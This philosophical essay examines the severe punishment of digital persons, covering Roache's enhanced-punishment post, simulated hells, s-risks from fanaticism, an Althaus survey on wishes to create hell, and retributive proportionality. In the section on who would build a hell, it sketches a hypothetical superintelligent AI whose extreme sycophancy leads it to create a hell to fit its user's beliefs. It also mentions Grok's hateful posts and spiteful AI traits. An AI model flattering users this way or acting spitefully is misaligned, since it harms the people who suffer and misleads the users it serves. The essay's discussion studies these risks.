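# Severe Punishment of Digital Persons: Retribution, Simulated Hells and the Case for a Cap

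## What punishments are in question, and who would limit them?

The severe punishment of digital persons, a subject in moral and political philosophy, concerns how a court or religious body might punish a mind that runs on a computer. Human punishment has always had limits even without laws to set them, because prisoners grow old, bodies give out under torture, and each year of imprisonment costs money. A mind on a computer need not age, has no body to give out, and might experience a thousand years in a working day. Some future communities may hold that the worst wrongdoers deserve suffering on that scale. This raises the questions of how much punishment anyone can deserve and whether an authority above these communities should set a maximum.

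### Roache's "enhanced punishment"

An early discussion of the idea was a blog post, *Enhanced punishment*, by the philosopher Rebecca Roache. In the summer of 2013 a British court gave life sentences, with a minimum of thirty years, to the mother and stepfather of Daniel Pelka, a four-year-old whom they had starved, beaten and finally killed. Roache, writing on the day of the sentence, called this "almost laughably inadequate". The couple would by law have food, clean cells, medical care and a complaints procedure, all of which they had denied Daniel. She asked whether technology could make such sentences more severe without inhumane methods, and described four techniques.

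The first punishment was lifespan enhancement. If medicine could halt ageing, a life sentence might last several hundred years, and everyone else's longer working lives could help pay for it. Anders Sandberg, who later worked with Roache on a paper about punishment and technology, pointed out in the comments that the same medicine would make existing sentences harsher without any judge changing them. Today, a prisoner sentenced to 1,000 years dies after serving about 30.

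The second technique was mind uploading, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run the mind on a computer. Using a figure from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Roache noted that a prisoner running a million times faster than normal would serve 1,000 years in eight and a half hours. A few more hours would allow centuries of rehabilitation. She seriously doubted that this would ever be feasible, because philosophers may never settle whether a scan would move the prisoner into the machine or only copy him.

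Her third idea was to change how long a sentence feels. Fear, some drugs and a lowered body temperature all seem to make time pass more slowly, and prison designers could use such findings to make the years drag. The fourth was to replace human guards with robots. Prisons have to keep inmates fairly content for the sake of the staff who deal with them, and robots would remove that reason for restraint. (One commenter doubted that it restrains much, given how cruel many prisons with human guards have been.)

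Many readers took this as a proposal. A writer in The New Atlantis, an American journal about technology and society, complained that the post contained no ethical objections to its own ideas. According to The Long and Short's *How radical life extension will transform how we think about punishment*, the *Daily Mail* wrongly called Roache a scientist, and the story grew into one about her leading a laboratory team. In March 2014 she added a note to the post saying that she did not advocate the methods. In a longer clarification, *The future of punishment*, she wrote that she endorsed none of them and that considering them was an exercise in philosophy. She also conceded to a reader that the first post was much more emotional than her usual writing.

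Despite the disavowal, her puzzle remains for retributivism, the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer or be punished, whether or not any further good comes of it. Retributivists usually also accept proportionality, which requires that a punishment be no more severe than the wrong deserves. In *More cyborg justice*, Roache (2014) used a stricter version, on which a punishment can also be too light. She argued that nobody would choose Daniel's last months over thirty years in prison, so his killers' deprivation was smaller than his, and current law allows nothing that would close the gap. She first thought that a pure retributivist would have to welcome any humane technology that did. She is not a pure retributivist herself, and she came to think the matter less simple, partly because it is hard to judge a punishment's severity from its length. Many prisoners on American death rows appeal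 to have their sentences converted to life imprisonment, so they evidently consider the longer punishment milder.

David Wallace, a commenter on the original post, thought the inquiry was beside the point because new technology adds nothing to the debate. Whips, racks and starvation diets already exist, he argued, and Britain doesn't use them because most people there think it wrong for a state to inflict that much suffering on anyone, even people who have inflicted it themselves. Britain has therefore already given up the idea that a punishment must match the crime in suffering. It need only be very severe in absolute terms, which thirty years in prison surely is. Anyone who still insists on a match can achieve it with the old instruments.

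Roache answered that she wanted neither torture nor an eye for an eye. She assumed that some punishments could be harsher than any present sentence without being torture, and called this range the "humanity gap". Whether the gap exists depends on where torture begins, which nobody in the exchange could say. Luke Davies, in *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment*, argued that speeding up a prisoner's mental processes would be psychological torture, because nothing outside could keep pace with his thoughts and he would be shut in with them. Davies thought a thousand years of simulated hard labour was little better. He admitted that he had no principle for distinguishing torture from severe but fair punishment. Sandberg replied that he suspected there might be no difference.

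Wallace seems to have the stronger argument about Britain. But his reasoning assumes a state that has renounced the rack, so it doesn't apply to a community that never did. The technology would let that community torture people for longer, because a person on the rack soon dies or passes out, and a mind on a computer doesn't have to.

### Digital persons and their time

Punishment, in the ordinary sense, is a burden that an authority deliberately places on someone for a wrong it believes that person has done. It need not hurt much. Roache mentions parking fines, curfews and making a vandal clean up her own mess. Tormenting a mind for amusement is not punishment, even if it feels similar to the victim.

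A digital person is a mind that runs on a computer and can suffer and be held responsible. It may be copied from a human or created on the computer. An instance is one running copy of a digital person. The distinction is unnecessary for humans, since each has only one body, but a computer could run a hundred instances of the same offender at once.

Subjective time is time as the mind lives through it, as opposed to clock time outside. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, take it to be proportional to the speed of computation, so that

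subjective time = clock time × speed-up.

At a speed-up of one million, an hour of clock time is about 114 years for a digital mind. A thousand years takes 8.77 hours, slightly more than the figure Roache quoted. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program produce twice as much experience as one. If so, a court can increase total suffering by adding instances as well as years, though measuring the severity of such a sentence is difficult.

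No digital person is known to have suffered punishment of this kind, and nobody has yet copied a human mind onto a computer. Whether computed minds can suffer is disputed. Bostrom and Shulman think they could, because they hold that consciousness depends on the right structure of computation, which silicon could carry out as well as neurons do. They reject the views of several philosophers, including John Searle and Ned Block, but acknowledge considerable disagreement about what makes a system conscious and what gives it moral status. The moral problem arises only if some computed minds can suffer, so the discussion from here on assumes that some could.

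### Many communities under one framework

Wallace could appeal to a moral view that most people in Britain share. The case is harder to make in a future of many self-governing communities with rival values, where some are committed to penalties that others find monstrous. The model for such a future is the "framework for utopias" in the last chapter of Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick, an American libertarian philosopher, thought that people differ too much for one society to be best for everybody. He listed Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and several dozen others, and asked readers to picture any utopia they had ever seen described with all of these people living in it. He proposed letting people found whatever communities they like and leave the ones they dislike, provided that nobody imposes a vision of the good life on anyone else.

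The communities themselves may be as illiberal as their members wish. They may restrict books and sexual behaviour. They may also require everyone who stays to follow every rule, since a commune that excused people from equal sharing would stop being a commune. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) also gives the example of a community that makes one form of worship central to public life.

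Nozick gave the central authority a small role. It would stop communities from seizing one another's people and property, settle conflicts they could not settle peacefully, and enforce each individual's right to leave. He saw that punishment poses a problem for this right, because someone may want to leave just after committing an offence for which the community means to punish him. He said only that the principles would clearly be complicated.

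The scheme depends mostly on consent. People may contract into restrictions that no government could rightly impose on them, and Nozick believed that a free system would even allow a person to sell himself into slavery. By the same reasoning, an adult could presumably agree to a penal code that includes torment. This reasoning applies much better to a convert than to someone born into the community, and Nozick granted that children present still more difficult problems. He later wrote that an "ethics of respect" is all any society should coercively demand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* describes this ethics as a set of negative rights, or rights against interference. It is unclear how far such rights would protect a convicted offender, since almost every theory of rights lets punishment override some of them.

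"Framework keeper" here means the authority, possibly a superintelligent AI, that enforces the few rules common to all communities. A superintelligent AI is one that far exceeds human beings in nearly every kind of thinking. Bostrom and Shulman describe a similar role for "treaty bots", AI systems engineered to enforce permanent treaties, constitutions or laws. They observe that treaty bots could uphold either minority rights or tyrannical rule, depending on the rules they are given.

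A keeper of this kind would have to look inside computers. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an owner of suitable hardware could create, imprison and mistreat digital minds without anyone outside noticing. They propose a digital inspector that has full access to a private machine, reports any crime, and then discards its memory of everything else. Nozick asked much less of his central authority. He claimed that his framework was equivalent to a minimal state, but Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* reports that the political theorist Chandran Kukathas rejects this claim. A framework with inspectors in every data centre would be even harder to describe as minimal.

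The floor is the minimum treatment owed to every mind in every community. It might, for example, forbid creating suffering minds for entertainment, which Bostrom and Shulman also oppose. The cap is the part of the floor that limits how severely any community may punish. It does not require anyone to punish, and a community that prefers mediation or forgiveness would stay well below it. Without a cap, a community could do to a convicted offender whatever the floor forbade it to do to anyone else.

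### A court's sentence and a religion's hell

A court applying a penal code could impose severe punishment. A judge finds that someone has committed an offence, and the code sets a penalty that a legislature can raise or lower. Even when the code is very harsh, people can argue about whether the penalty is the right size.

Severe punishment could also come from a religion enacting its picture of hell. A simulated hell is a computed environment built to make its inhabitants suffer as punishment. Doctrine sets the penalty and may say that it never ends, and believers may feel they have no right to shorten it. Believing in hell does not require them to build one, since they can leave damnation to God. The two sources overlap where a religious community runs its own courts, but the distinction is still useful because an argument about how much punishment is fair may persuade a legislature but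 not a church.

Iain M. Banks's science-fiction novel *Surface Detail* (2010) is the fullest fictional model of the religious kind. Many civilisations in the novel can record a mind and run it after the body dies. Some give their dead a pleasant afterlife, while others have built Hells in keeping with their traditions and torment the dead in them. Two academics, Prin and Chay, enter the Hell of their own species to bring back evidence, and only Prin gets out. The civilisations that want to abolish the Hells are fighting those that want to keep them in a simulated war, whose result both sides have promised to accept. When the abolitionists start to lose, they decide to break the promise and carry the war into the physical world. Banks makes it plausible that a society with an old belief in hell would build one once it had the technology, and that the people running it would see themselves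 as upholding a tradition, though a novel is not evidence that anyone would do this. On a large enough scale, such Hells would cause far more suffering than has existed so far, a danger known as a suffering risk.

In the first of two invented examples, the murder case, a court sentences an offender and 99 copies of the offender to 1,000 subjective years of pain each for one murder, run at a million times normal speed. The punishment totals 100,000 subjective years, and if all 100 instances run side by side, it is over in less than nine hours of clock time.

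In the apostasy case, a religious community sentences members who renounce the faith to a simulated hell without end. Because the sentence is endless, it has no total length to calculate, and running it on a faster computer would not bring its end any closer. Other communities would also disagree about whether the apostates had done anything wrong, which is a more basic question than how much to punish them. Many would say they had not, whereas nearly all would accept that the murderer had done a grave wrong.

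## Why are retributivism and sadism counted as risks for the far future?

A small group of researchers studies how the future could contain vastly more suffering than the present. *A typology of s-risks* (Tobias Baumann, 2018) sorts the possibilities by cause. Baumann calls a possibility a suffering risk, or s-risk, only if it would involve several orders of magnitude more suffering than exists today. Factory farming therefore doesn't qualify, although he uses it as his first example of how an s-risk could arise.

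### Suffering as a by-product and as an aim

Farmers keep animals in miserable conditions because that is the cheapest way to produce meat, and few of them want the animals to suffer. Baumann calls this kind of risk incidental. An agent pursues some other goal, and the most efficient way to reach it causes suffering that the agent either doesn't care about or doesn't care enough about to avoid. His future examples mostly concern computed minds. Developers might find that such minds learn faster with pain signals, and an advanced AI might simulate huge numbers of people to predict how real ones will behave. Baumann also counts violent entertainment as an incidental risk, presumably because most audiences would be content with fictional pain. But his precedents include gladiator fights and public executions, and some of those spectators may have wanted to see real suffering.

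A natural s-risk involves no powerful agent. Wild animals suffer from hunger, disease and predators, and similar suffering would be a natural s-risk if it were common on other planets. Baumann worries least about this kind, because nobody has observed alien life and he sees little reason to expect a new source of natural suffering on that scale.

In an agential s-risk, somebody causes the suffering on purpose. Baumann discusses three motives: sadism, hatred of an outgroup, and retributivism. He suggests that a minority of future agents might enjoy inflicting pain, as some humans do. He hopes that such people will be rare and that law and social pressure will restrain them, but technology could multiply the harm that each could do. He also lists sadism, along with narcissism and psychopathy, as a personality trait that makes powerful individuals more dangerous, and gives Hitler and Stalin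 as examples. He discusses retributivism only as a motive, and illustrates it with the extraordinarily cruel punishments of past and present penal systems.

Baumann uses "retributivism" more loosely than philosophers of punishment do. He means seeking vengeance for actual or perceived wrongdoing, which would cover a blood feud. A retributivist in the stricter sense holds a view about what people deserve and need not feel vengeful. If she also accepts proportionality, she has to oppose the "excessive criminal punishment" that Baumann gives as his example. The belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer can lead to an s-risk only if the believer also thinks that they deserve an enormous amount of suffering, or that an enormous number of people are wrongdoers.

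The motives can strengthen one another. Baumann thinks war tends to have this effect, because extreme conflict encourages sadism, tribalism and the wish for revenge together, and the two sides may also threaten worst-case outcomes to make each other yield. Suppose a community wins a long war and tries its captured enemies. Hatred would make the judges severe, and a belief in desert would give them a respectable reason to be. Some of the people who volunteered to run the prison might enjoy the work. If the community also had the technology to carry out its sentences, the result could be terrible even if none of the three motives were very strong.

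Baumann calls his scenarios informed guesses and allows that together they may make up only a small part of the total danger. He also warns against availability bias, the habit of treating an example that comes easily to mind as typical. This warning applies especially to simulated hells, because they are very easy to picture.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026), an essay by David Althaus and colleagues, discusses deliberate suffering at much greater length. One reader questioned its emphasis. By his estimate, the suffering of wild animals is between a thousand and a thousand trillion times worse than any tragedy that ideology has caused, so he was far more worried that people would preserve nature as it is. A co-author replied that people who love wild landscapes don't value the pain in them, so many would accept a way to remove the pain and keep the landscape, perhaps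 in return for resources. Someone who wants the wicked to suffer can't accept a similar compromise, because the suffering is what he wants.

That argument seems right. It explains why deliberate suffering would be harder to get rid of than incidental suffering in a rich and technically capable civilisation, where nobody would need factory farms to produce cheap meat. But it doesn't show that there will be more deliberate suffering than incidental suffering. Indifferent people are very common, and a civilisation could fail to remove incidental suffering because nobody bothered.

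### Sadists and fanatics

In *David Althaus's Shortform*, a set of brief forum posts that preceded the essay, Althaus distinguishes two kinds of people who might want others to suffer. Sadists enjoy inflicting suffering, while fanatics may believe it is morally good to inflict it on wrongdoers, who may include everyone outside their ideology. He considers fanatics perhaps more worrying.

Althaus and colleagues give several reasons for this ranking. Malevolent people, meaning those with marked narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy or sadism, are mostly out for themselves. Their wishes tend to be opportunistic, so others can probably buy them off. Many also know they have these traits and wish they didn't. A fanatic is more likely to endorse his own cruelty on reflection, pursue it systematically, and make sacrifices for it. In the murder case, a sadistic jailer might get bored with the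 hundredth instance, but one who thought the sentence just would have a reason to run all hundred to the end.

The two types overlap. The authors believe that Hitler, Stalin and Mao were both malevolent and fanatical, and they suspect that some people would adopt a doctrine of punishment to excuse a taste for cruelty. An observer could hardly tell such a person from a sincere believer. A cap on punishment at least avoids this problem, since it limits the sentence whatever the judge's motive.

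### How fanaticism could remove the limits on retribution

Ideological fanaticism here means absolute certainty combined with a division of humanity into good and evil camps and a readiness to use any means, including extreme violence. Strong conviction alone does not qualify. Martin Luther King Jr. held views that were radical for his time, but he listened to evidence, sought allies across racial lines and rejected violence.

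Their argument about punishment starts from the claim that most people's intuitions about punishment are at least partly retributive, for which they cite the psychologist Kevin Carlsmith's 2006 paper on retribution and utility, among other work. These intuitions are usually tolerable because most people want to punish only a fairly small number of serious wrongdoers, and don't want even those to suffer extremely or for ever.

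Fanaticism can remove both limits. A fanatic may regard mere disagreement as a crime, so he thinks far more people deserve punishment. He may also see his enemies as irredeemably evil, in which case no amount of suffering would reform them or settle their debt. The members of Islamic State who burned prisoners alive filmed it and proudly distributed the footage, so they evidently felt no need to hide it. Fanatical movements can also enter "purity spirals", in which members prove their loyalty by demanding harsher and harsher measures, and a person who proposed merely executing the enemy might look like a traitor.

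History offers suggestive evidence for this step. Courts once sentenced people to burning, to hanging, drawing and quartering, and to lingchi, Chinese execution by slow slicing. Torture was systematic in the Nazi camps, the Gulag and the Khmer Rouge's prison at Tuol Sleng. Althaus and colleagues acknowledge that these systems also served to deter, extract information and control the population. They argue that the suffering often went beyond what those purposes needed, which points to retribution. The excess could equally point to sadism among the guards, or to officials who had stopped caring.

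The authors also count fanaticism among the main causes of eight of the ten worst episodes of intentional mass killing since 1800. This is rather weak evidence about endless punishment, because those regimes mostly killed their victims. The authors concede that torture is probably a better guide than deaths to the worst future suffering, but say they counted deaths because they are easier to measure.

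Advanced AI could also let a regime inflict extreme suffering on an unprecedented scale, potentially forever and at fairly small cost. At the speed in the murder case, eight thousand instances would together live through eight billion years in each year of clock time, about as many as all living humans do. Eight million instances would live through a thousand times as many, which is roughly where Baumann's definition begins to apply, at least if we leave animals aside. The cost depends on how much computing a mind requires, which nobody knows.

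Technology might also make cruelty easier for the person who orders it. Killing once meant getting blood on one's hands, but the crew of the Enola Gay, the aircraft that bombed Hiroshima, only had to release a bomb. With a sufficiently capable AI, a person might only have to state a preference.

Fanatical regimes today rule only a small part of humanity, which limits the damage they can do. The last step in the paper's argument is that ruling a small part may not limit the damage in the future, because even 1% of the reachable universe could contain suffering on an astronomical scale. Suppose that a future civilisation has a billion times the present population and that fanatics govern 1% of it. They would govern ten million times as many people as are alive now. Someone who weighs happiness against suffering might still judge that civilisation good overall because of the other 99%, but they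 would have to defend that judgment to people with no prospect of release.

One reader doubted that ideology deserved so much of the blame. The Mongols killed on an immense scale because they wanted an empire and had the military means to take one, and he concluded that imbalances of power are the real danger. One author replied that a pure conqueror has no reason to make anyone suffer forever. This is a good reply on the narrow subject of punishment, since a conqueror who has won gains nothing from a hell except perhaps deterrence. But the reader's broader point still holds, because a fanatic can't punish people he has no power over.

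### Who would build a hell?

The paper presents the religious route as more worrying than the secular one. Its authors know of no serious theologian who has ever advocated building a technological hell, and they expect the danger to come from confused or wilful misreadings of doctrine. Christianity and Islam both reserve judgment to God, so most believers would see a human attempt to take over the task as blasphemy. Many believers also reject a literal, endless hell.

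They describe three ways this could happen. One is that some believers may want to make scripture come true. Islamic State put disproportionate effort into holding Dabiq, a Syrian town of little strategic value, because a saying attributed to Muhammad places an apocalyptic battle there. A movement that fights for a town to fulfil a prophecy might also build a place that its prophecies describe.

In their second scenario, nobody orders the AI to create a hell. AI systems today sometimes show sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A superintelligent AI with an extreme form of this tendency might rearrange the world to fit its user's beliefs, creating a heaven and a hell because the user expected them to exist. It might even present them as God's work. A believer who would never have dared to build a hell could then end up with one. This is the most speculative of the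 three scenarios, since it requires an AI that can create populated worlds but still treats flattering its user as a way of serving them.

The third possibility is that new technology and old doctrine combine in a way nobody has foreseen, perhaps in a new sect or in one powerful person's private theology. This can't be ruled out, but its likelihood is hard to estimate because nobody knows what form it would take.

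Many people already think apostasy, the offence in the second invented example, deserves severe punishment. The authors estimate from a 2013 Pew Research survey covering 39 countries that about 350 million Muslims support the death penalty for leaving Islam, though they stress that the vast majority of the world's two billion Muslims are peaceful. Execution is far less severe than an endless hell, but the estimate suggests that a future community might treat leaving the faith as a grave crime, which many Western readers may find the hardest part of the example to believe.

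On the secular route, a regime would punish "traitors" or "counterrevolutionaries" instead of sinners. Even humane people can have retributive fantasies. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* with a fantasy of paralysing and blinding Hitler, then giving him a cancer that makes every moment feel like an eternity in hell. Sapolsky is adamant that he would never want to act on it. The paper attributes this attitude to his neuroscientific understanding of human behaviour, but notes that such an understanding may not restrain other people's retributive wishes.

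### A survey on creating hell

Althaus and colleagues at first found these scenarios extremely far-fetched. They then surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and kept 1,084 (about 35%) after removing unreliable responses. To be included, respondents had to pass two attention checks, report answering with complete honesty and give a valid age. Their answers also had to total no more than 110% when they were asked what proportion of humanity deserves an extremely happy life and, later, what proportion deserves unbearable pain for ever.

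Participants rated their agreement with three statements on a seven-point scale. The first was that if hell did not exist, people should create it to punish all the evil for ever. The other two were that the world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain without end, and that the participant would create one if able to.

Agreement alone was not enough for the authors' main measure. They called a participant "consistent and concerning" on a statement if he or she chose 5 or higher on the scale and also gave two matching answers elsewhere. Asked how long the most evil people should experience extreme pain, the participant had to choose "Forever" from a list that began with "Not at all" and included minutes, hours and millions of years. Asked what share of humanity deserves unbearable pain for ever, he or she had to answer at least 1%. These are the shares of participants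 who met all the conditions:

| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell if it doesn't exist | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system of endless pain for the deserving | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

The 1% condition is stricter than it looks, because 1% of humanity is about 80 million people. A participant who wanted endless pain only for Hitler and a few thousand others should have answered zero and not been counted. Still, more than half of the retained participants answered 1% or more, and a quarter answered 7% or more, which is over half a billion people. If they meant it, the first ordinary limit on retribution, that it applies to few people, is weaker than the authors assume.

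There is good reason to doubt that all of these respondents meant what they said. People who take online surveys for money often hurry, and some may have read the questions as asking whether they were for or against evil people. Inconsistent answers were common. In Pakistan, 51% agreed that people should create hell, but only 25% also chose "Forever", and 10.5% met all the conditions. Only 13% of the Pakistani participants had passed the initial screening. Pakistanis answered the first statement much like the other non-Western samples and fell into the lower group because fewer of them answered consistently, so their result doesn't show that they hold milder views than Turks or Saudis.

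A stricter sample of 748 people, who were fluent in the survey's language, wrote answers that showed serious engagement and did not contradict themselves about the two proportions, gave similar but somewhat less retributive results. This supports the general finding, though the small fall suggests that careless answers account for part of the original figures.

Translation may have changed the meaning of some questions, even though professionals did it. The samples were also unrepresentative. The main British and American participants came from one recruitment platform and those in the other four countries from another, so some of the differences between countries may be due to the platforms. Among Americans, 39% of those recruited through the first platform were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% of those recruited through the second. If the 1,084 people were spread evenly over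 the six countries, there would be about 180 in each, and a figure of 20% would have a margin of error of nearly six points either way.

The most serious doubt is whether a person's answer to an abstract question predicts what they would do. The authors admit that such answers are notoriously unreliable, but reply that the gap between answering and acting may shrink, because a person with a powerful AI might only have to say what they wanted. This assumes that the AI would act on a careless answer without asking again or describing what would follow. Many of the participants might well withdraw their answer after seeing a single person being punished.

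The survey also offers some evidence about motive, since wanting to create hell correlated with sadism at 0.25. It measured sadism with a short questionnaire, the ASP-8, chosen because none of its items mention people deserving to suffer, so that the two measures wouldn't overlap. The correlation is modest. Squared, it means that each measure accounts for about 6% of the variation in participants' rankings on the other, and plenty of people who wanted a hell were not especially sadistic.

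Several items about fanaticism correlated slightly more strongly, at between 0.26 and 0.37. The strongest was the statement that society should uphold the participant's core beliefs without exception, whether or not others agree. The authors infer that fanatics and malevolent people are more likely to favour extreme punishment. The direction is plausible, but some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which would by itself raise the correlations. The authors also concede that wanting endless punishment is arguably fanatical by definition, since it combines certainty, hatred and extreme means. To that extent, a link between the two isn't an independent finding.

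On a cautious reading, a minority in each of these countries, perhaps one person in ten or fewer, holds something like this view. In an ordinary democracy, they would lose every vote on the subject. Nozick's scheme, however, lets people leave and found communities with others who share their values. Those who hold this view could then be the majority in some community, and the few who hold it most seriously would have the strongest reason to move there.

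### Would AI soften these wishes?

One hope is that powerful AI would help people think better. If an AI served the wishes its user would have after learning more and reflecting longer, a would-be torturer might turn out to want something else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed a version of this idea called coherent extrapolated volition. He suggested that a terrorist group wise enough to build an obedient superintelligence might also be wise enough to see that it should not simply dictate its current commandments to the AI.

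Althaus and colleagues doubt that this would work. A fanatical group could steal the technology and would then need no wisdom of its own. They also think many fanatics want above all to be proved right. Yudkowsky's formula refers to what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were, and a religious fanatic may wish to be more devout and less hesitant. Althaus and colleagues imagine a theocratic leader in 2040 who has overseen thousands of executions. To correct his beliefs, an AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities, and an AI devoted to his interests might decide to spare him that.

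This may underestimate how far reflection can change people. Some do leave fanatical movements, and the authors themselves say that many fanatics are capable of reform. But an AI that pushed its user towards reform would be following somebody else's standard, and whoever wrote that standard would in effect have imposed a common rule on the community.

An AI might also have cruel dispositions. The authors cite 2025 work by a researcher named Taylor on "s-risk-conducive properties", traits that could lead a powerful AI to cause vast suffering, largely by starting or escalating conflicts. They recommend that developers train AI systems not to be spiteful, punitive or hateful towards outgroups, and that independent testers check for such traits before release. Their example of a failure is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which posted extreme antisemitic and racist messages in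 July 2025 and called itself "MechaHitler". The episode shows that a company can release a chatbot that writes hateful text, but it is weak evidence that any AI wants anyone to suffer. A framework keeper's dispositions would matter a lot, however, because a vindictive keeper would endanger every community at once.

### Would fanatics lose anyway?

The authors think fanaticism is more likely to die out than to take over the world, because it starts from a weak position. Among authoritarian states, they count only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as clearly governed by fanatics. Together these countries have about 2% of the world's population and 0.5% of its economic output. Liberal democracies have roughly 75% of world output, and the leading AI companies are mostly American.

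Fanatics also make poor allies, because each movement regards the others as enemies of the truth. Their dogmas also deprive them of knowledge. Nazi Germany's nuclear programme failed partly because the regime rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics", and many of the scientists it drove out went to work for its enemies. Given the choice, most people would rather live in a free and prosperous country than in one on a permanent crusade.

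The paper gives exceptions to all of this. Hitler and Stalin, who should have been natural enemies, cooperated for almost two years. The Soviet Union did rigorous science where its weapons depended on it, and stole some of the technology it couldn't develop itself. North Korea stops its people from leaving. If a fanatical group obtained superintelligent AI early, it might entrench its rule before its weaknesses could undermine it.

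A more basic problem is that these are mostly reasons why fanatics would fail to conquer everyone else. They have much less bearing on whether a fanatical community could survive in its own territory. In January 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 74% chance that power would remain divided among several actors after transformative AI arrives. The authors fear that a divided world could become permanent. Stalin and Mao held power until they died, and AI surveillance would make a revolt harder still. Outsiders might be unable to break through a well-defended border, or unwilling to try because they respect other cultures, value autonomy highly, or doubt that digital minds can suffer.

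A framework of protected communities would change these odds in two opposite directions. The Nazis and the Khmer Rouge fell to foreign armies, and a framework keeper that stopped communities from attacking one another would protect similar regimes from that fate. But it would also enforce a right to leave, which North Korea's rulers would be unlikely to survive. A cruel community would probably lose members and stay small. The right to leave would least help people already under sentence, because they are the ones the community would most want to keep.

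Althaus and colleagues also warn that granting every group broad sovereignty could give fanatics unchecked power within their own domain. They suggest that the most important provision of a future "intergalactic constitution" may be a universal ban on deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being. Such a ban would seem to cover both the murder and apostasy cases, unless the community could persuade the keeper that its members had agreed to the penalty when they joined.

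## What limits does retributivism itself set on punishment?

Retributivists who accept proportionality already accept a limit on punishment, whereas a universal ban on extreme suffering would come from outside a community. If outsiders could show a community that punishes harshly that its sentences break its own principles, they might not have to force anything on it.

### Desert as a reason and as a limit

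Positive retributivism holds that the guilty should get the punishment they deserve, while negative retributivism holds only that nobody may get more than they deserve. Michael Moore, an American legal philosopher, is the best-known modern defender of the positive view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014), he thinks desert is necessary and sufficient to make someone liable to punishment, and that it gives society a duty to punish.

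The entry illustrates the appeal of this view with a rapist whom illness has left unable to hurt anyone. A judge could send him to a tropical island of his choice, as long as he regularly reported to a prison there and posed for a film in prison clothes. The film would deter others because the public would believe that he was suffering. Many people still feel that he would be getting away with his crime, and a positive retributivist agrees.

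Negative retributivists usually think the purpose of punishment is something other than giving offenders what they deserve. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that punishment exists to prevent crime, and that fairness restricts it to the guilty. In the murder case, if the offender deserved 1,000 years of pain, a positive retributivist would have a reason to continue to the last day. Moore allows other considerations, including cost, to outweigh that reason, but a fast computer might make the cost very small. To justify the full sentence, a negative retributivist would need to show that the last few centuries prevented some crime that a shorter sentence would not.

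On both views, excess punishment wrongs the offender. Someone who deserves ten years but serves twelve is in the position of an innocent prisoner for the last two. Kolber notes in *Punishment and Moral Risk* (2018) that retributivists often insist a court may never over-punish purposely, knowingly or even recklessly.

The encyclopedia entry argues that negative retributivism is unstable. If desert sets the limit, then the offender deserves punishment up to that limit, and saying that someone deserves something normally implies that there is a reason to give it to them. Negative retributivists deny that any such reason exists. They could instead say that a wrongdoer forfeits the right not to be punished. They would then have to explain how much of that right he forfeits, because an offender who had forfeited all of it would have no grounds for complaint against a thousand years of pain.

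### Two scales with the same ranking

Most retributivists measure desert by the gravity of the wrong, which depends on the harm and on how much the offender was to blame for it. Ordinary crimes are fairly easy to rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to the Notion of Retributive Proportionality* cites research in which people from many backgrounds gave surprisingly consistent rankings, even for thefts that differed only in whether the thief walked into an open garage or broke into a locked house. Different kinds of wrong are harder to compare. Hart asked, for example, whether negligently causing the destruction of a city is worse than deliberately wounding one policeman.

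In *Proportionality, Censure, and the Principles of Sentencing*, Andrew von Hirsch defends the view that the seriousness of an offence should decide the severity of the sentence. His distinction between ordinal and cardinal proportionality is now standard. Ordinal proportionality concerns how sentences compare with one another. Equally blameworthy offenders should get equally severe sentences (parity), worse crimes should get harsher ones (rank order), and the gaps between sentences should reflect the gaps in gravity (spacing). Cardinal proportionality concerns how severe the whole scale is. *Retributivism and Proportionality* gives the example of ten years in prison for pickpocketing, which would be disproportionate even in a system that followed every ordinal rule.

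Suppose that two communities agree completely about the relative gravity of five crimes. They use the same kind of prison and count sentences in subjective time. One community's scale runs from a day to 20 years and the other's from a year to 10,000 years (the middle figures on the severe scale are rounded):

| Crime | Mild scale | Severe scale |
|---|---|---|
| Petty theft | 1 day | 1 year |
| Burglary | 2 years | 1,000 years |
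| Serious assault | 5 years | 2,500 years |
| Rape | 10 years | 5,000 years |
| Murder | 20 years | 10,000 years |

Burglary is a tenth of the way up both scales, assault a quarter and rape half. Both communities therefore satisfy parity, rank order and spacing, although sentences for crimes above petty theft are all about 500 times as long on the severe scale. By the severe community's standards, 1,000 years for one murder is too lenient, because burglars get the same. The murder case exceeds that community's maximum only if we add the 100 instances' sentences together to get 100,000 years, which assumes that one offender is serving all of them.

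Someone used to the mild scale would probably object first to the lowest penalty on the severe one, a year for petty theft. The community could answer by cutting the penalty for theft to a day and for burglary to two years, while leaving murder at 10,000. Spacing would then become a real constraint, because the community would have to explain why the gap between burglary and murder is so large. But no one could prove the community wrong, because there is no unit for measuring the gravity of crimes.

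Theorists have mostly dealt with the problem by choosing anchors. A legal system fixes the penalties for a few crimes within a range that seems acceptable, then uses the ordinal rules to set the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that such a scale applies only in the jurisdiction that chose the anchors. That may be tolerable among countries whose penalties for murder differ by a decade or two, but anchoring doesn't help much when penalties differ by a factor of 500.

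The principle of parsimony, which requires a state to inflict as little suffering as its purposes allow, lowers the anchors, but only within a range that somebody has already accepted. A community that thought a murderer deserved between 5,000 and 10,000 years could satisfy parsimony by choosing 5,000.

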